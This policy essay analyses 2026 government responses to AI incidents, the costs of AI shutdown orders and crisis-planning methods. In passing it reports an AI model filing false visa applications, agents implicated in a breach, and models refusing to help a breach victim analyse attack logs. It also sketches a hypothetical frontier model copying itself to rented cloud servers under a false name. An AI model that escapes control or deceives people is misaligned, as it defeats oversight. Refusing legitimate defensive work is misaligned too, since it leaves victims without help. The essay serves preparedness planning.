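On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the FTC's chairman is a member. The group has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

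The task force made its first demand within days, after learning that an AI model had submitted false visa applications. It required AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this duty "not optional", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. But it did not explain how it would check compliance or what penalties companies might face, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes.

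The task force then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a reporting process. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in October. Clayton said on October 17 that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

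A demand without penalties may be too weak, because an honest report can be expensive. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that prosecutors and people suing a company could use its reports to show what it knew and when. Let D be what a report costs the company, h the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and X the extra cost of having hidden it. Reporting is cheaper than silence if:

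D < h × (D + X)

This simplifies to:

X > D × (1 − h) ÷ h

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost the company $50 million. If a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming out, reporting is cheaper only if the extra cost of having hidden it exceeds about $117 million. If the chance is only 5%, as it might be for a breach like Australia's, that extra cost must exceed $950 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents that outsiders might never have found, so money is clearly not their only motive, but a less scrupulous company might stay silent.

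### The November outages

In November 2026, several important American computer systems failed within a week. The causes in the table come from the companies and officials concerned.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft's email and Teams services | A hidden flaw in a software patch from July |
| November 13 | Air traffic communications | A newly installed router |
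| November 16 | Banking services at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| November 17 | The NSA's classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

The aviation failure stopped flights across the country for four and a half hours, the longest halt since September 11. People in the United States and Britain began panic buying generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

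Many people suspected an attack or a rogue AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that if the failures were a coincidence, it was the greatest "in the history of the world", according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said that pure coincidence was statistically improbable and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, such as AI.

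Clayton told a House committee on November 18 that the outages were separate and resulted from maintenance and technical changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, because investigators had found no suspicious traffic or traces of intruders and nobody had claimed responsibility. In the same interview, he passed on an unnamed technology expert's theory that AI had overloaded older systems by rewriting code too quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

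The detailed explanation of Microsoft's failure requires no attacker. According to Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026), it developed as follows:

1. In July, Microsoft installed a patch with a hidden flaw on the gateway servers that handle its email traffic.
2. About 15 hours before the outage, it moved Teams traffic onto the same servers, which had already lost 14% of their capacity.
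3. The extra load triggered the flaw, and some servers failed.
4. An automatic system moved their users to the remaining servers and overloaded those too. More than 80% stopped responding in less than two hours.

AI may still have made such failures more common. Clayton linked the NSA outage to a patch for a flaw found with AI, although according to a report cited in The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), nobody has established how the flaw was found. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued that AI was exposing so many flaws at once that organisations had to repair them faster than their systems could handle. This could explain the NSA outage, but it fits the aviation failure less well, which followed the replacement of old cables and the installation of a router.

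Hurried repairs could produce a cluster of outages even if none of them caused another. As an invented example, suppose that major outages happen independently, on average once every two weeks. The chance that a year would include a week with at least six is about 1 in 1,400. If hurried repairs raised the average to two a week, that chance would be 58%. The apparent cluster also grew because reporters were looking for more cases. After the first failures, they counted even an hour-long problem with the National Weather Service's website.

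Officials were right not to order any AI systems offline, because there was no evidence that a model was attacking anything and a shutdown might have taken away tools that engineers needed for repairs. But some of their reassurances went beyond the evidence. Trump said "It's fine" on November 17, the same day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause of the aviation failure was still unclear. Investigators can sometimes rule out an attack before they find the cause, but they need to explain how.

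Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account and report by December 1. The request was sensible because even a 2% chance of an attack on this scale would justify the small effort of getting a second opinion.

### The attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry

On the night of November 26, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an intrusion and took some services offline as a precaution. Two days later, it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Pensions and benefits continued as normal. The ministry acted much faster than Services Australia because it noticed the attack itself and didn't have to wait for a developer to report it.

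AI's role in the attack is much less certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not named the tools, methods or attackers. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) stresses that Burnham's statement was not a completed forensic finding.

The claim is plausible because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, but AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The rise makes it more likely that any new attack involved AI, but it doesn't show that this one did.

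Burnham used the attack to argue that humans must always keep control of AI. But if criminals directed the tools, humans were in control, and better ways to contain runaway agents would do little to help.

Burnham also ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of the ministry and a rapid assessment of defences across government. Those measures make sense whether or not the attackers used AI, so the government did not need to settle that question before acting.

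### Underreaction, restraint or slow institutions

The case that governments underreacted is most convincing on reporting requirements. OpenAI kept the Australian breach to itself from August 12 to September 10, although the July attack had already shown how serious such events could be. A rule requiring companies to report an intrusion within three days of discovering it would have cut that delay from 29 days to no more than three. The added burden would have been small, since OpenAI was already investigating. The United States still had no such national rule at the end of November.

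Restraint is easier to defend on shutdown orders. Suppose that there was a 5% chance of another breach, which would do $100 billion of damage, and that an order would cost $1 billion. If the order would prevent half of the damage, its expected benefit would be $2.5 billion. But if OpenAI's own shutdowns had left only a tenth for the order to prevent, the benefit would be $500 million, less than the cost. (These figures are also invented.)

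That argument depends on whether OpenAI had contained the problem. The company had misjudged its agents on June 27 and again when it resumed testing on July 7, so officials had good reason to send inspectors. No public account mentions an inspection, though one would have cost far less than a shutdown and would not have interrupted anyone's service.

Clayton defended restraint more broadly in a television interview on September 30. He rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing AI, and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with the harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws may help a company like Hugging Face recover its losses, but they don't ensure that a victim learns of a breach.

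Slow institutions explain much of what happened in Australia. The warning arrived in a public inbox shortly before a weekend, and staff rated the incident as low impact, but nobody decided to ignore it. The United States took 75 days after OpenAI's announcement to create the Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due 195 days after the announcement. This pattern fits the earlier prediction that governments rely on easy or voluntary measures until a visible disaster.

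The new Democratic majorities in Congress plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus, which can't order companies to do anything but will assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response.

### Comparison with the June order

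In June, the US government took two Anthropic models offline about a day after a warning from Amazon, although no known disaster had occurred. Slowness therefore can't fully explain its response to the Hugging Face breach.

The government had some good reasons to treat the cases differently. Fable was available to the public, whereas the model behind most of the July breach was for internal use only, which made export controls a poor fit. Officials also say that Anthropic refused to withdraw its models voluntarily, while OpenAI began its own shutdowns before the White House commented.

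The administration's dispute with Anthropic is not a complete explanation either, because the White House had also told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

None of these differences explains why officials did so little to obtain evidence in July. They had restricted a product in June before publishing evidence of serious danger, yet when they had evidence of a real attack in July, they left most of the investigation to OpenAI, the company responsible. A proportionate response would have been to send inspectors and legally require OpenAI to hand over its records, and to order a shutdown only if the company failed to contain its agents.

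The breach also showed that overly strict safeguards can hinder the victims of an attack. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Fable and an older Claude model, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then turned to GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The filter that Anthropic added to satisfy the government may not have caused the refusals, since the older model refused too. But officials who demand stricter filters should also make sure that attack victims can get help quickly.

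## What restrictions and shutdowns cost the economy

The earlier examples used invented figures, such as $20 billion, for the cost of restricting or shutting down AI systems. A more careful estimate has four parts:

- **Lost output.** An insurer that uses a model to read claims processes fewer of them while the model is off.
- **Knock-on failures.** Garages wait for the insurer's payments, and their customers wait for their cars.
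- **Financial losses.** Investors may decide that AI companies are worth less and stop paying for new data centres.
- **Lost innovation.** Temporary rules may stay in force and discourage people from developing new products.

Output falls within hours of a shutdown, while lost innovation may take years to notice. Adding up the costs can also count some losses twice. When a developer's share price falls after an order, it falls partly because investors expect lower profits, so adding the fall in market value to the lost profits would double-count part of the loss.

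### Sales, substitutes and Hulten's theorem

Economists often start with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

fall in total output = (input's sales ÷ total output) × fall in the input's productivity

If an input's sales equal 1% of the economy and it becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by 0.1%. Only the input's sales matter, so a supermarket chain and an electricity company with equal sales would be equally important.

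The theorem is accurate for small changes in an efficient economy. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends it to large ones, where the loss also depends on how easily firms can replace the input and how industries are linked. Including these effects almost triples the estimated damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output. Rapid rises in the oil price came before almost all US recessions, although the oil industry seems too small to matter so much. Baqaee and Farhi's result helps explain this puzzle, which Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) describes.

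A standard formula shows the effect of substitution. Let a be the input's share of the economy, x the share of the input that remains available, and σ a measure of how easily firms can replace it. Output, as a share of its normal level, is then:

[(1 − a) + a × x^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)]^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

(When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes x^a.) For an input that makes up 1% of the economy, it gives these losses:

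| How easily firms can replace the input | Output lost if 1% of the input disappears | Output lost if 90% disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| With some difficulty (σ = 1) | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| With great difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 0.01% | 8.3% |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1% | 90% |

Multiplying shares, as in Hulten's theorem, gives 0.01% for the small loss, which is correct in every row but the last. For the large loss it gives 0.9%, which is correct only if firms have a perfect substitute.

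AI services probably move up this table as a stoppage continues. In the first hour, a firm whose software relies on one model may have no replacement. After a few days, its programmers may have connected the software to another model. Switching will still cause some disruption, because providers differ in capabilities, price, speed and reliability (*TokenBank*, 2026). Rivals also need spare capacity, and AI chips are scarce. If a model with 30% of all use disappeared, the others would have to handle 43% more work to replace it.

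### An illustrative stoppage

Suppose that a government stops most commercial AI systems in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States. The inputs are illustrative:

1. AI systems support 3% of output, or $900 billion a year.
2. The stoppage eliminates 40% of that output, or $360 billion a year.
3. The loss is therefore about $1 billion a day, or $18.7 billion over 19 days.

A 19-day shutdown would last about as long as the June withdrawal of two Claude models, although that order affected far less of the economy. If other software and manual work recovered 80% of each day's loss from the third day, the economy would lose about $2 billion in the first two days and $3.4 billion in the next 17, or $5.3 billion in all. A government that stopped only one model might keep losses near this lower figure. If it stopped every advanced model at once, customers would have much less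 to switch to.

The share of output lost is uncertain. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) cites research finding that AI assistants raise the number of tasks software developers complete by about a quarter. Losing the assistant would therefore reduce their output by a fifth, half the share assumed above. Customer-support workers who had used an assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed, presumably because they had learned from it. But if a model handles customers on its own, shutting it down stops the work completely.

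The estimated loss from an AI stoppage varies widely with the assumptions. Without substitutes, a 19-day stoppage would cost about $3 billion if AI supported 1% of output and the stoppage eliminated a fifth of that. It would cost about $47 billion if AI supported 5% of output and the stoppage eliminated three fifths of that.

Delays can also continue after the systems return. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) cites methods that treat the backlog after an outage as a queue. If an office receives 100 claims a day and can process 120, a five-day stoppage leaves 500 claims waiting, and the office needs 25 days to catch up. But it would still process as many claims that year as it would have without the stoppage, so multiplying daily output by the length of a stoppage can overstate the loss.

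### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and attempting to read the missing one crashed the computers, according to an expert interviewed for Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026).

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the most widely quoted estimate of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, counted only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that about a quarter of them had a disruption, at an average cost of $43.6 million each.

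Health companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, followed by financial companies with $1.15 billion and airlines with $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. These figures cover lost revenue and extra expenses, but leave out losses to smaller companies, foreign companies, and passengers who missed events or work. They may also overstate the loss to the economy as a whole, since a traveller who could not fly with one airline may have paid another.

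### The Microsoft outage and the cost of an hour

Microsoft's email and Teams services failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes in November 2026. The consulting firm Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *When the Cloud Goes Down*. That is about $16 for each of the 430 million people who use the software. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts American losses from that outage and other recent ones at more than $6 billion.

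The disruption spread far beyond offices. Some British hospitals cancelled operations or went back to paper records, and urgent cancer referrals were delayed. British police could not receive crime reports online, and a European bond repurchase had to be halted, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also had trouble with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft's.

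A day without these services therefore cost about seven times as much as a day in the illustrative AI stoppage. The Microsoft outage came without warning and hit software that offices use all day, so firms had little time to find substitutes. This suggests the example's steady $1 billion a day may be too low for the first day of a broad stoppage and too high for later days.

Surveys of companies give much higher costs for individual firms, but they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of an order. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports an average cost of $1.85 million an hour for a serious outage, a figure from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. At that rate, a 19-day stoppage would cost one company $844 million. The same article cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than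 $100,000 in total. Surveys like these ask about failures that stopped a company's important systems. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* notes that such sources do not model what a company loses when somebody withdraws a single component.

### Outages of AI services

AI services fail often, which gives researchers a closer comparison. Wu collected 5,868 outages at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. At companies that develop models, 709 disruptions relevant to software developers lasted between one hour and a day, averaging about 3.6 hours.

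He compared these outages with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to about 67% of its expected level. It was at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running kept trading as usual.

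For these traders, an outage mostly delayed new work. But they are unusual because their programs have to act faster than a cloud model can answer, and so can't rely on one while running. An outage would immediately disrupt a call centre that uses a model in every conversation. Wu's data also don't show what would happen after three weeks, when delays in one project might have begun to hold up others.

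### National internet shutdowns

Governments have cut whole countries off from the internet, usually during protests, elections or exams. Estimates of the cost depend heavily on the method.

Egypt's government blocked internet and mobile services for five days in early 2011. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. The estimate covered lost sales of telecommunications and internet services, which made up 3–4% of the economy, but left out losses in tourism, call centres and online shopping. In a $30 trillion economy, the same 3–4% would be $2.5–3.3 billion a day.

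Deloitte estimated in a 2016 report for Facebook that an internet shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, or about $800 million a day for a country of 340 million. That year, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries had cost $2.4 billion. He calculated this from each country's output, the length of the shutdown and the internet's share of the economy. The illustrative AI stoppage uses the same kind of calculation, so West's total is not evidence that the calculation works.

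| Disruption | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion in all | Direct losses of the largest US companies |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | About $7 billion in a day | Wider economic losses |
| Egypt's internet, 2011 | $18 million a day | Lost sales of telecommunications and internet services |
| Internet of a country the size of the US, by Deloitte's method | About $0.8 billion a day | Estimated effect on total output |
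| Most commercial AI, illustrative | About $1 billion a day, less with substitutes | Lost output of dependent services |

An AI stoppage should cost less than an internet shutdown of the same length, because a country that loses the internet also loses almost all of its AI services. But Deloitte's method puts the cost of a 19-day internet shutdown no higher than the $18.7 billion estimated for a 19-day AI stoppage. Deloitte's figure is ten years old and probably too low for an economy that now does much more online, but the comparison is still a reason to treat $18.7 billion as a high estimate.

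### A fall in AI investment

The financial losses could be far larger than the lost output. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), AI companies grew from a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2022 to about half in June 2026. The index accounts for around half the value of the world's shares, so AI companies in it make up about a quarter of the world total.

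They are also borrowing more. The largest owners of AI data centres are on course to issue more than $305 billion in bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). An order could affect these lenders as follows:

1. The developer loses revenue while its models are offline.
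2. Investors expect further orders and lower their forecasts for other developers too.
3. Developers rent fewer data centres and buy fewer chips.
4. Companies that borrowed to build those data centres have trouble repaying their debts.
5. Lenders charge more, including to firms that have nothing to do with AI.

Some technology companies also invest in AI developers that then buy their products, so a loss at one company can reduce another's revenue and investments.

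The Bank of England modelled a correction in which US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and companies pay 3.5 percentage points more to borrow, compared with governments. In this scenario, British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, although few listed British companies develop AI. Higher borrowing costs account for about half the fall in output and lower share prices for about 36%. British banks had already passed stress tests at least as severe.

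In a scenario the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October, a sharp fall in AI investment would reduce world output by 1.1% and American output by 1.8% by 2028 (*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt*, 2026). An IMF official thought even this was unlikely to cause a global recession. In a $30 trillion economy, 1.8% is $540 billion a year, about 29 times the cost of the illustrative stoppage without substitutes.

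Both scenarios start with investors being disappointed by AI's profits or its effect on productivity, not with a government order. A suspension of a few weeks would not by itself reduce long-term profits much. Anthropic would lose about $3.5 billion in revenue, at its third-quarter rate, if all its products were offline for 19 days. Orders with no end date, or a series of orders against several companies, would be more likely to change investors' expectations.

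Recent falls in share prices have done limited damage to other markets. When AI shares dropped in July 2026, investors who had bought with borrowed money had to sell, which made the fall worse, but it did not spread to other core markets, according to Key4biz's *AI, allarme bolla della Banca d’Inghilterra*. South Korea's main index lost 5.5% on October 13 as AI shares fell across Asia (The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026)). In late November, major indices were 4–6% lower than three months earlier, again with limited effect on other markets, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. These falls were much smaller than the 45% fall in the Bank of England's scenario, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a real crash.

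In the decision rule, the expected cost of a slump is its probability times its size, q × M. A 2% chance of causing a $540 billion slump would add $10.8 billion to an order's expected cost, twice the cost of the stoppage with substitutes. But officials should count only a slump that would not have happened without the order, because the incident itself would also frighten investors. An order that contained the incident quickly might prevent a larger slump.

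### Rules that outlast the emergency

Temporary rules cost far more if they become permanent. Suppose that they reduce the economy's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. Output would be $30 billion lower in the first year, $60 billion lower in the second and $150 billion lower in the fifth. The total over five years would be $450 billion, and the economy would stay smaller even if growth then returned to normal. (This ignores other growth.)

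Nobody knows whether lasting emergency rules would reduce growth by that much, or at all. Europe's data protection law offers a rough comparison. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Their study measured what users lost from missing out on useful apps, but not the value of the privacy they gained. The comparison is also limited because most app developers are small, while frontier AI developers can afford lawyers.

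Clear rules might increase the use of AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that uncertainty is often a bigger obstacle than regulation, and that companies are more willing to invest when they understand the requirements. He also warned that regulators could do economic harm if they used a kill switch too readily or without clear standards. Both effects seem plausible, and their relative size probably depends on whether companies know what would get a restriction lifted.

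### How much harm an order must prevent

These costs imply a minimum probability at which an order is worthwhile. The table assumes that the order would prevent half of the harm.

| Cost of the order | $7 billion of harm | $100 billion of harm | $1 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion, with substitutes | Never worthwhile | 11% | 1.1% |
| $16.1 billion, adding a 2% chance of a slump | Never worthwhile | 32% | 3.2% |
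| $18.7 billion, without substitutes | Never worthwhile | 37% | 3.7% |
| $455 billion, with substitutes and lasting rules | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 91% |

(The last row is harsh on lasting rules, because they might go on preventing harm for years.)

A government should therefore not stop most commercial AI systems to prevent another failure on the scale of the Microsoft outage, even if it knew one was coming. At $10 million a life, as in the 737 MAX calculation, the order would have to save about 530 lives with substitutes, or 1,870 without them, to justify its cost. An incident could pass California's threshold for a catastrophic risk and still be much too small to justify a general stoppage, though it might easily justify withdrawing one model.

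If the threatened harm is $1 trillion, even the order without substitutes passes a cost-benefit test at a probability of 3.7%. Opponents who cite only the daily cost of a shutdown leave out the harm it could prevent. The broad estimates of cost are less uncertain than the probability of such a disaster, so better economic data would help officials more in choosing between measures than in deciding whether the danger was real.

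### Who bears the cost

An AI shutdown would cost some industries more than others. In the CrowdStrike outage, the average loss ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. A factory can often make up for a lost day with overtime, but an airline can't sell seats for a day that has passed. After an AI shutdown, a software company with a flexible deadline could probably make up the lost time more easily than a hospital with patients waiting.

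Small firms have fewer ways to protect themselves. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can spread their work across many models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. A firm of ten people may also have nobody who can connect its software to a new supplier.

Insurance covers little of the loss. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10–20% of the CrowdStrike losses it counted, because many policies have low limits and require companies to pay the first part of a loss. For the Microsoft outage, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses of $300–500 million, or 4–7% of the $7 billion. Service contracts give customers credits after an outage, but these rarely match their losses. Policies and contracts might also exclude government-ordered stoppages.

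Countries that import AI services can lose access because of a decision they had no part in. Countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, would lose orders if AI investment fell. That investment has made these four economies grow faster, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so a restriction or shutdown in either could hurt suppliers in all four countries. Poorer countries that use few AI services would lose little output directly, but they would still pay more to borrow if credit became scarce.

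### Would compensation help?

Compensating companies for a shutdown order would move its cost to taxpayers without reducing it, but could improve decisions about when to order one. Officials may order shutdowns too readily if they never have to pay for them, and may wait too long if the money comes from their own budget. Paying from a central fund would remove that reason to wait, and publishing the amount afterwards would discourage unnecessary shutdowns.

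If the government compensated a developer for every sale lost to the order, the developer would have less reason to make its models safe. The case for compensating its customers is stronger, because they did not cause the danger. But full compensation would give them less reason to keep a backup, and the government would have to check thousands of claims about what might have happened without the order. A fixed daily payment to small firms, up to a limit, would be cheaper to administer.

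American law often would not require the government to compensate companies for losses caused by its restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A company that asks a court to restrain a rival usually has to post a bond, which pays the rival if the order proves wrong, but the federal government doesn't have to post one. According to *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*, courts have upheld very large bonds where a company documented lost profits, lost market share and the cost of relaunching a product.

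### Would backup requirements help?

A backup can reduce the loss itself. In the illustrative stoppage, substitutes save $13.4 billion. If there were a 5% chance of such a stoppage each year, they would be worth up to $670 million a year, or only 0.07% of the $900 billion in output that depends on AI. A rule requiring every business to keep a second supplier could therefore easily cost more than it saved. Requiring one makes more sense for hospitals, payment systems and emergency services, because other people depend on them and their failure can cause deaths.

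The calculation leaves out ordinary outages, which are much more common than government orders. After the November failures, the Bank of England said financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). A payment company that can switch models during a three-hour outage gets some value from its backup every year, even if the government never orders a shutdown.

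A second supplier helps only if it does not fail at the same time. Two AI services may run in the same data centre or rely on the same sign-in system. An order might also cover all frontier models at once, which would make a contract with another frontier developer useless. A hospital would then need an older model that the order allowed, or enough staff who still know how to do the work themselves.

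## Plans and safeguards set before a crisis

Before an AI emergency, a government could pay for preparations such as backup models, trained staff, laboratories, response teams or spare generators, but it can't afford to prepare fully for every possible incident. Governments usually choose what to prepare for by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials prepared for one. Their plans did not allow for people spreading a virus without having symptoms, as some people with Covid-19 did.

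In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues expect ranking risks to work even worse for AI, because experts' forecasts differ so widely. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including many that worry AI researchers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments instead imagine many different emergencies, work out what a response to each would require, and prepare the capabilities that many of the responses need. Defence planners have used similar methods since the early 2000s.

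### From scenarios to capabilities

The method has five steps:

1. Planners choose classes of danger. Mengesha and colleagues use loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the concentration of power in a few hands.
2. For each class, they choose three either-or questions. For loss of control, the questions are whether the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and planners look for a scenario to fit each combination.
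3. They list what a government might need to do. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing computing power. The full list has 65.
4. They rate every capability in every scenario. Is it relevant? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
5. They choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which each capability passes.

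Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes if it is relevant, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores at most 2 for side effects. An "insurance" rule applies only to global catastrophes and threats to human existence. It passes a capability if the response would fail without it and it scores at least 2 for effectiveness, however bad its side effects. Every scenario counts equally, so there is no need to judge which is most likely.

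### One scenario, step by step

One case Mengesha and colleagues mention is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose it does so on a Monday, using a false name. (The timeline and ratings are invented.) On Tuesday, the cloud provider notices odd payments. On Wednesday, the developer confirms that the files on the rented machines are its model. By Saturday, providers in three countries are hosting copies.

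Planners might first consider the power to make a cloud provider stop particular machines. They look for the earliest moment when the measure is needed, a well-meaning government would know enough to use it, and it could reach its target. On Monday, the measure is needed but nobody knows it. On Tuesday, the provider knows only that a customer looks suspicious. All three conditions first hold on Wednesday, so planners rate the measure as if the government used it then. It would be highly effective because every copy of the AI is still with one provider.

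Unprepared officials with no legal power over the provider and nobody there to call probably couldn't manage this in the three days before the situation gets worse on Saturday.

| Capability | Effectiveness | Would the response fail without it? | Side effects | Ready without preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 2 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Stop the rented machines | 3 | Yes | 2 | No |
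| Disconnect the region's networks | 2 | No | 3 | No |

A government following the no-regret rule would prepare the first two capabilities but not the disconnection, because of its side effects. If the model had instead spread to thousands of computers that nobody could list, a disconnection might have no substitute. It would still fail the no-regret rule but could pass the insurance rule, so a government that wanted protection against the worst cases would prepare for it.

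### Which capabilities recur

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and they call the results tentative. Bringing institutions together and working with other countries ranked highest under nearly every scoring rule. The exception was a rule that counts only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Bringing institutions together met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system. Coordination therefore seems widely useful but rarely enough to end an emergency.

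A response to loss of control looks hardest to improvise. The pilot's estimate of the gap between what a response would need and what a government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response would work only 28% of the time. Perfecting only one, such as the shutdown order, would raise this to 31%, while improving all 12 to 98% would raise it to 78%.

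The method reduces the need for prediction but doesn't eliminate it. If every scenario counts equally, planners who include more cyberattacks give more weight to the tools for stopping them. American planners gave terrorism similar weight in the 2000s, when it featured in 12 of their 15 national scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios has this effect, and they publish their either-or questions so that others can see what it favours.

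The ratings also rank capabilities by priority, but they don't determine how much to spend on each one. For that, a government still needs some idea of the probability and the loss, as in the earlier decision rule. The number of ratings is another obstacle, since rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios on five criteria would take 9,100 judgments from each person who rated them all.

### What the main proposals would change

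Four sets of proposals would fill different gaps in a response.

| Proposal | Main change | When it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, on loss of control | Shared warning signs, reporting and protected channels for employees | Only the developer knows that something is wrong |
| Center for a New American Security, on federal readiness | One lead agency, contingency plans and regular exercises | Several agencies share responsibility |
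| Gruetzemacher, on containment and resilience | Graded measures, and a society that can withstand them | Narrow measures have failed |
| Chatham House, on international crises | Draft treaties and crisis duties for AI institutes | Several countries have to act together |

Writing for RAND, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommend that developers write down when a problem should go to more senior staff. A government would need its own version of that rule, because a developer's judgment about when to call for help was part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach.

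*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, recommends that the government make the Commerce Department's AI testing centre the federal lead on AI risks and fund it adequately. It also recommends drafting a plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Having this plan ready would give officials an alternative to improvising with export controls.

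CNAS argues that a practised response would prevent a panic that could hold back American AI for years. It compares this risk to what happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the American nuclear industry may have begun to decline several years before either accident. The November outages are better evidence that confusion alone can frighten people.

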